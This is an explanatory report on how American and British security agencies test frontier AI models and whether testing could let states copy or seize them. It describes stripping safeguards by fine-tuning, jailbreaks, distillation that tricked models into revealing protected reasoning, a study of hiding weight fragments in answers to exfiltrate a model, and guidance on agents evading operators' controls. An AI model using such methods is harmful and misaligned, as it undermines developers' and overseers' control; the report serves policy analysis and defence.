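# National security agencies as testers of frontier AI models, and the fear that states will take the models

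## Who tests frontier models for governments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the term covers systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The American and British governments test such models for dangers to national security, often before the public can use them, and intelligence and defence bodies take part. Testing requires some access to the model, which leads to the fear that a state could use that access to copy a private company's model, adapt it for the state's own purposes or take it over.

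Copying a model means copying a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer trains the model with a program that processes enormous amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting the weights until the model answers well. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

Developers use safeguards to prevent dangerous uses of a model. They train it to refuse certain requests and add filters, usually smaller AI systems called classifiers, that flag or block suspicious questions and answers. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and remove most of the refusals with some further training.

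In pre-release testing, an outside body examines a model before the developer offers it to the public. The testers want to know how much the model could help someone cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen, and how easily that person could get around the safeguards. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. The testers worry most about false negatives, in which they miss a dangerous ability that the model has. This can easily happen, since a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because the tester asked badly, and the testers can't always tell which.

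### Levels of access

At minimum, a government can test a frontier model by using the public product like any other customer. This is a useful check of how the model behaves with every safeguard on, but it shows little else. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards hide how capable the underlying model is, and that limits on the number of questions can leave too few answers for sound statistics. This testing also happens only after release, so anything dangerous that the testers find is already on sale.

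With hosted access before release, the model stays on the developer's computers, and the tester sends questions and sees only the answers. Auditors call this black-box access. It lets testers find dangerous abilities and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) while the developer still has time to act on them. If the developer also shows the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, a tester can often tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so the result depends heavily on their skill in asking. They also have to trust the host. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists cases where a provider updated a model during an evaluation, or swapped in a weaker version under heavy load without notice.

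Some developers go further and host a version without safeguards, which has no filters and was never trained to refuse requests. If this version fails at a task, that is much better evidence that the model can't do it. Comparing it with the ordinary version also shows how much protection the safeguards add. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the tester sees only the model's answers. But it makes a large difference to what a state could do with the model, because the tester can now use a system that will help with things the public version refuses. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could have such a model assist in a cyberattack.

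In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing body in the US Department of Commerce, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), a release from its parent institute, NIST. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

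Testers with access to a model's internal workings can find evidence that its answers don't show. For example, they can read the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose the model would name the right chemical in one answer out of a hundred. A tester who asks fifty times has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it, while a tester who can read the probabilities sees it straight away. Charnock and colleagues call this grey-box access, and include under it some view of the model's intermediate calculations and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal.

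Full, or white-box, access lets the tester read and change a model's intermediate calculations and see how small changes in its internal numbers would affect the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that auditors with this access can mount stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly. White-box access has also uncovered dangerous behaviour that questioning the model missed. But giving testers access can expose the model's design. Word probabilities alone can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that deeper access could let someone recover internal parameters, possibly even weights. They also note that a developer can grant most of this access through a controlled interface, or on its own premises, so that the weights never leave its servers. A tester can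 therefore have white-box access without possessing the model, although people easily confuse the two. Few outsiders get either, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

The last form of access is a copy of the weights on government machines. The tester can do everything described so far, for as long as it likes, on a version that nobody can swap or update. This probably reveals only a little more about what the model can do than full internal access does, but it gives the tester much more secrecy. Under hosted access, the tester's questions pass through the company's computers, and those questions can reveal secrets. Once the government has its own copy, the developer can no longer watch what the tester does or switch the model off. NIST's release states that the May agreements support testing in classified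 environments, but it does not mention weights or who would hold them there.

Hosted access is also cheaper for government testers, because running a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and they have little. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026) that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the companies whose models it tests.

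Developers limit how long outside testers have with a model, as well as how deeply they can examine it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had a week or less. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers for voluntary access up to 30 days before release. With only a week or so, testers mostly have to run tests they already have, so finding no problems is weaker evidence that none exist.

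### Three kinds of state tester

Civilian institutes exist to measure what AI systems can do and to help industry make them safer. The American one is CAISI (by November 2026 its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), and the British one is the AI Security Institute, AISI. Neither is a regulator. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page assigns the centre to lead unclassified evaluations. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but does not list nuclear weapons. The centre coordinates with the Departments of Defense and Energy and with the intelligence agencies on classified matters.

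Signals-intelligence agencies, such as the American National Security Agency (NSA) and the British GCHQ, collect intelligence from foreign communications and computer systems and help protect those of their own governments. They are well placed to judge how well a model can hack, and they also have uses for one that hacks well, so testing a model can be hard to separate from using it. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that American intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to run Claude Mythos against highly secure government systems (NDTV published the story as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). The model identified weaknesses within hours, though the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The agencies were using the model to test their own computers, but anyone watching would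 also have learned a good deal about the model.

Defence and nuclear bodies fight wars and build and maintain weapons. Defence ministries deal with frontier models largely as customers. A week before the CAISI agreements, the Pentagon announced deals with seven AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (2026). The most relevant nuclear body is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

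These bodies can test models together. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. When a developer signs an agreement with CAISI, which is civilian, staff from other parts of the government may therefore also test its model.

The main argument for having security agencies test models is that they have access to classified knowledge. A tester has to know whether a model's answer is right. Anyone competent can check a claimed software flaw by running the code, but only people who know how warheads are built can say whether a step in building one would work, and the state keeps that knowledge classified. Similarly, an intelligence agency that follows foreign hackers can tell whether a model offers them anything they don't already have, while an outside researcher has to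 judge from published information. The agencies also have staff with security clearances, and buildings and computers suitable for secret material, although they have had to catch up on computing. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration approved its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data.

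### Claude and nuclear-weapons questions

An AI company cannot lawfully gather nuclear weapons secrets to check whether its model reveals them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turned to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency's specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and then tested its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. They tried to get the models to help with harmful uses of nuclear technology, including weapons.

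The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed to be a first for a frontier model. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use. Such networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so the model presumably ran inside the environment and not on Anthropic's ordinary servers. That would put the arrangement between hosted access and a government copy. Axios did not report who controlled the weights. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, given the sensitivity of the testing, so it is not publicly known whether either model revealed anything it should not have.

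After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. As a safeguard, the company used the list to build a classifier that checks conversations with Claude as they happen, and announced it on 21 August 2025.

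Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier. The NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of them from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to the agency, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

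These are the company's own figures, from what it called preliminary testing, and the one about false alarms is weaker than it looks. The three figures imply that roughly a quarter of the test prompts were harmless, or perhaps 80 of the more than 300 reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Finding no false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate of 3 or 4 percent. Most real users who ask about nuclear weapons are presumably students or readers of the news, so that rate would produce far more false alarms than genuine cases.

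When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it flagged as dangerous some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A further step, in which another tool summarises flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

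The exchange of material matters as much as the classifier's accuracy to the question of what a state gains from testing. The NNSA questioned the models in its own secure setting, and Anthropic received a list of warning signs and confirmation of its labels. According to Anthropic, the classifier work did not require the company to receive classified weapons data or the government to receive user conversations. Testing was not fully separate from use, since Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the same partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which is a customer's concern as well as a tester's.

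The arrangement was also vulnerable to politics. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. An NNSA spokesperson responded that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

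## What state appropriation of a model means

People who fear that governments will take frontier models have several acts in mind, some of which require much more access than others. Appropriation here covers five of these acts: using a model beyond the agreed test, copying it, compelling access to it, controlling its release or its customers, and seizing it or the company that made it. In each case the state acts without the developer's free agreement, so a defence ministry that buys a model and keeps to the contract has not appropriated it.

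### The five acts

A state goes beyond the agreed test when it uses its access to a model for another purpose. For example, an agency that is supposed to measure how well a model finds software flaws might use it to search a foreign government's network for them. Hosted access is enough, especially if the hosted version has no safeguards. The developer can end the use by cutting off access, but the agency keeps the answers it already has, and a list of unrepaired flaws in popular software could be useful for months.

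A state can also get this kind of use without testing anything. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some questions to the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi models had reached Claude. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says that one of them had links to China's army and was about analysing surveillance camera footage.

A state can copy a model by copying its weights or by distillation. Copying the weights gives the state the model itself, but the state must either have the weights on machines it controls or break into the developer's machines. Distillation means training a second model on the first one's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities, which requires only hosted access. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. When outsiders do it without permission, the Frontier Model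 Forum, an industry body, calls it adversarial distillation.

Testers may also learn how a developer builds its models. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that a company can keep weights on secured servers, but insights about algorithms can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A tester who spends weeks beside the developer's engineers could learn some of these insights without copying a file.

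Compelled access means that a law or an order requires the developer to open the model to the state. The state needs legal authority over the developer or its computers, but it needs no earlier access, because the order can demand any level, from hosted access to a copy of the weights. On paper, the American testing scheme is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which makes access subject to requirements on use, nondisclosure and intellectual property. The executive order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

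A state controls release or customers when it decides whether a developer may offer a model, or to whom. It can do this without ever having had access to the model. Ten days after President Trump signed that order, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the ban as an escalation in its article *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. The controls did not require Anthropic to hand over anything, but for most of that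 time the company could not sell its best models to anyone.

Seizure, the most drastic act, means that the state takes the model's weights or takes over the company. In the United States, the government might then owe compensation for taking private property. A state doesn't need test access to seize a model, but it does need people who can run the model and computers powerful enough to do so. Better models may overtake the seized one within months. A state that takes over the company may also get the staff who can train the next model, provided they stay.

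### A month of answers and a copy of the weights

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 1 terabyte. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about 2.2 hours. If the weights sit on government machines, even a one-day test gives the government ample time to copy them. The developer would struggle to check whether the government had kept a promise to delete them afterwards.

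Now suppose the agency instead has thirty days of hosted access, and the model produces 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for it, roughly the output of a hundred conversations running at once. By the end, the agency has about 13 billion tokens of training material, but it does not have the model, and another year of questions would not change that. To use the material, it would have to train another model on it, perhaps one whose weights are public, and see how much of the ability carried over.

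Training a second model would take little computing power. The usual rule of thumb is about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, which comes to about 8 × 10²¹ operations for a second model with 100 billion parameters. A hundred modern AI chips, each managing 400 trillion operations a second, would finish in two or three days. A large intelligence agency would have enough computing power for this, but its model might well not be as good as the original.

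Weights could in principle leak through hosted access too, but only if an attacker controls the server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies such an attacker, who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. With the traffic the paper assumes, a 1-terabyte model would leak in about a day. The paper estimates that its method of checking answers would extend this to more than 200 days, by which time the model might no longer be worth stealing. A tester who only sends questions does not control the server, so the danger comes mainly from intruders and insiders. If the model runs on a government machine, however, the possible attacker does control the server, and the developer may have no way to check the answers.

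### Evidence on distillation

Most of the evidence on how far someone can copy a model by querying it comes from commercial rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which produces a training signal for a new model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

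These figures come from Anthropic, the injured party, and outsiders can't check the account data it used to identify the culprits. But other companies describe similar campaigns. Google reported one involving more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

A month of government testing could produce text on a similar scale. Thirteen billion tokens would make 16 million answers of about 800 tokens each. The Chinese campaigns may well have drawn longer answers, since coding tasks tend to need them. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has since said it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from abusive networks, far more than 13 billion. Some of that traffic probably wasn't distillation, because these networks also carry requests from unrelated customers.

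It is much less clear how much ability the copiers gained. In April 2026 a White House memo said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Sokhansanj (2026) argued in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that nobody knows enough about how much distillation contributes. He pointed out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three, about 1 percent of the total, yet its models are among China's most powerful. Anthropic, however, says that the Chinese developer Zhipu drew hacking abilities from American models for its GLM-5.3. The American testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable at cyber tasks of any model with public weights, but that doesn't show how much of this ability Zhipu could have achieved alone.

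Sokhansanj also objected to calling distillation theft. The distiller never obtains weights or code, and the answers it collects are ones any customer could get, so they are hard to protect as trade secrets. He accepted that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning or its word probabilities, but said in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. By the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* had provided some evidence. It described operators who, starting in early July, had manipulated the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking into any database.

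Anthropic considers a model's chain of thought the most valuable material for distillation, and has built new defences around it. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, these have cut the reasoning that distillers extract to between a tenth and a hundredth of what it was. The figures come from internal evaluations, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company does not know how long the defences will hold. The defences protect the model from customers, but a developer that shows testers the chain of thought gives them what distillers had to trick the model into revealing. Testers with grey-box access may also get the word probabilities.

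It would also be hard to catch a tester who was distilling. *DistillGuard* (2026), which evaluates defences against distillation, notes that a provider can't tell a single distillation query from a legitimate one. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns, such as huge numbers of repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills, but a thorough test of hacking ability would look much the same. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) observes that a copier can use all its queries on one high-value ability. An agency that wanted its own hacking model could therefore collect much of the material it needed just by running the agreed tests many times and keeping the answers.

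### The fear as five premises

The fear that testing will lead to appropriation can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. The access that testers get is enough to use or copy a model.
2. The agencies that test have their own uses for it.
3. The rules on keeping and reusing test material do not stop them.
4. The state can override a developer who refuses.
5. Testing makes all this likelier than if the state never tested.

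The fourth premise makes the first less important, because a state that can override a developer has little need to smuggle a model out of a test. The fifth premise makes the argument an objection to testing. Without it, the others support only the conclusion that powerful states are dangerous to AI companies, whether or not those states test models.

The first premise is true of using the model, at least while the agency has access. Whether it is true of copying the model depends on where the weights are. If the government holds them, it can copy the model in an afternoon. If it has only hosted access, it can make an imitation, which would probably be weaker than the original and best at whatever the agency tested most. For a signals-intelligence agency that would be hacking, so a copy that was mediocre overall might still be worth having.

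We need facts about particular agencies and countries to judge whether agencies have their own uses for the models, whether the rules restrain them, and whether the law lets them override a refusal. Those facts come later, but we can already partly answer whether testing makes appropriation more likely.

### Two states, one of which tests

The fifth premise is true if a state that tests frontier models before release is more likely to appropriate a model than a state that never tests them but has the same laws, the same agencies and similar AI companies.

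Only a state that tests a model can use it beyond the agreed test. A testing state is also more likely than other states to copy the model's weights if its tests put them on government machines, but hardly more likely if they don't. The difference is smaller for distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. Anyone who can open accounts can do this, and the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of it had no testing agreement. A testing state's advantage is that it may get the model earlier, without safeguards and with its reasoning visible.

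Neither state needs to test a model to compel access, control its release or seize a company, but testing could make these acts more likely by showing officials which models are worth the effort. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, after classified testing of their cyber abilities. The NSA would therefore have a list of the models best at hacking before the public could use them. The other state would have to wait for the release and then buy a subscription, a delay of weeks for most models. Its disadvantage would be greater with a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to a small number of trusted partners.

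Testing also creates connections between the government and the developer, such as working accounts, cleared staff on both sides, and perhaps a version of the model that already runs on a secure network. These would save a lot of time if the government later decided to take more. But a state that buys AI for its classified networks, as the Pentagon does, builds most of the same connections without testing anything, so testing is only partly responsible for them.

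The effect of working habits is harder to judge. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with evaluators, and a significant allocation of computing power. A company that has agreed to such requests several times may find the next one harder to refuse, and officials may come to think of the access as theirs. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. In this case, the pressure may even have come before the wider testing, although Anthropic described its promises as building on nearly two years of joint work.

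But testing can also remove the ignorance that leads a government to do something drastic. The best example so far is the June episode, when the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. The government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic then found that many weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. If the government had run these comparisons first, it might never have issued the order.

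That reading favours testing, but the United States had already worked with Anthropic on pre-release testing for nearly two years when it imposed the controls, three days after launch. It is also unclear whether the new test results ended the controls, because in the same period Anthropic offered the government more access and trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

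Test results can also alarm a government. If officials learn that a model can break into systems that nothing else can, they have a strong reason to want it for themselves and to keep it from everyone else, and testing tells them this while only the developer has the model. They have less reason to interfere with a model that can do no more than its rivals. So testing probably makes the drastic acts less likely for most models and more likely for the few most capable ones.

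## The American and British institutes and their security partners

Britain and the United States announced their civilian testing institutes during the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both governments called them AI safety institutes but dropped the word "safety" in 2025. Security bodies in both countries had taken part in testing from early on, though after the renaming it looked as if their role was about to grow.

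### The new names of 2025

The British government set up its institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute planned to test models for abilities that could help with weapons or hacking, effects on society, weak safeguards, and the risk that people would lose control of them. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* lists their examples: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers also said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

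Little of the research seems to have stopped. The technology secretary said the AI Security Institute's work would not change, and the institute's chair said it had concentrated on security from the start. In October 2026 its homepage still featured its study of how chatbots persuade people, which has more to do with effects on society than with weapons. The main addition was a team working on criminal misuse.

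The American institute changed more than the British one. The Biden administration had placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, and its plans covered risks to individual rights and public safety as well as to national security. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute's remit no longer included individual rights and concentrated on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

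CAISI also gained the jobs of assessing foreign adversaries' models, including for hidden back doors, and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies. The second job makes CAISI partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests, a role that AISI does not have.

### AISI's links with GCHQ and other security bodies

AISI's connection with GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, began before the institute had its current name. In September 2023 GCHQ's director joined the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became the institute two months later. When ministers renamed the institute, they said it would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend themselves against hackers.

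The two bodies are now working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced this work and reported two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The pilots were defensive, but the ability to find vulnerabilities could also serve GCHQ's intelligence work.

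GCHQ and AISI also work together in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024. Its partners include the NCSC, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and several universities, among them Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. They study how AI changes the threats to national security and how to protect AI systems from attack. As far as is publicly known, developers do not submit unreleased models to the laboratory.

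The defence laboratory is more directly involved in testing. It belongs to the Ministry of Defence and employs the country's specialists in chemical and biological defence. UKAuthority reports that it works with AISI to assess the risks of frontier models. Its scientists can presumably judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, much as American nuclear specialists could judge Claude's answers about warheads. The criminal misuse team, whose stated job is research on crime, works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police and for MI5, the domestic security service.

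No statute created AISI, which began as a directorate of the technology ministry. In July 2026 the UK government moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and has long coordinated national security policy (UK government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). In September AISI's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). These changes brought AISI closer to the centre of government but gave it no new powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it still cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

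Much less is public about staff and data. AISI's job advertisements have asked for security vetting and warned that some posts need higher clearance, but they don't show how many people come from GCHQ or go back to it. It is also unclear what AISI passes on after a test. Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may give GCHQ information for its official functions without breaching a duty of confidence, so a confidentiality clause with AISI would not by itself prevent an official from giving GCHQ a developer's test results. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

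### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the companies committed to provide major new models before and after release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks.

Three months later the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The defence members included the National Security Agency (NSA), and the energy members included ten national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. They were to share expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.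 The NSA thus had a formal route into civilian testing before President Trump returned to office and before "safety" was removed from the institute's name. NIST's announcement of May 2026 describes the taskforce only as a group of interagency experts, so the membership may have changed.

That announcement covered the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier partnerships as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. All five developers therefore now have agreements with CAISI that were made or renegotiated under the Trump administration.

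CAISI often receives models without their full safeguards, staff from other agencies may join its tests, and those tests may be classified. An NSA specialist could therefore use a less restricted version of a developer's model on a classified network that the developer's own staff cannot access, even though the developer signed its agreement with a civilian standards body. How often this happens is not public.

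In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such a method might let an agency test a model on secret questions without showing them to the developer, while the weights stay with the developer, which would give agencies less reason to ask for a copy of the model.

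### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI's position began to weaken even as it gained new partners. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. Some officials thought this was related to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials then told CAISI to take down the May announcement while they finished Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA a leading role in assessing models' cyber abilities.

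In June, a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, but a national security memo from the same period left it out of a section on AI threats.

The halt arose from a dispute over who should lead. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Other officials complained that the executive order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow new models. This account rests on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

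In about April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to help manage CAISI, according to a later Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing, and the dispute looks less like interference in another department.

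Some members of Congress sided with CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in late June the House science committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. A few days later Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish again. According to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), his letter argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

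CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research by November. It had been given its third name after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The director who took over after April had resigned within months, and the head of NIST was filling in. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters had reported a similar plan to move three senior officials to the White House under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

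Some of CAISI's work has still come out despite the halt. In the autumn it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls. It wrote them with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It also helped Scale AI build DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale published the test and evaluated roughly 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The public can therefore still learn something about how models behave from CAISI's partners, but not what the government concluded about a particular model.

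CAISI's role as the industry's main contact is also less secure. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The companies that signed September's voluntary accord with the White House have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). CAISI could end up as a small technical office between an intelligence chief and private auditors.

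### Developers' trust in security testers

Developers kept working with the institutes after they changed their names. Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement with AISI, and CAISI's agreements with developers rose from two to five. Testing has also helped the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. The company fixed them within one business day. Access had not been guaranteed when the institutes still had "safety" in their names. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, and it wanted the government to name any that had refused.

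Cooperation is weak evidence of trust, though, because a company that refuses a test may offend a government that buys its products and can restrict its sales. Companies' requests while officials are still debating the rules are better evidence, and in June 2026 OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, cited CAISI's sophisticated testing and its relationships with the leading companies. Developers thus seem comfortable with a civilian body that tests for security risks, but less comfortable with putting security officials in charge.

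This doesn't show that developers fear the state will take their models. Analysts quoted by the Hindustan Times gave a different reason, that security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release. A delay would cost the developer money immediately, while appropriation is a remote possibility that a company hoping for defence contracts has little reason to raise in public. The public statements therefore can't show how much developers worry about appropriation.

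British testers have a different mix of incentives. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But a country without a leading developer also has more to gain from a copy of someone else's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged Britain's dependence on foreign technology in October 2026, after the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology", he said, you have to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). If a developer caught Britain misusing a test, it could stop sending models. That risk probably restrains Britain more than the United States, where the largest developers are based.

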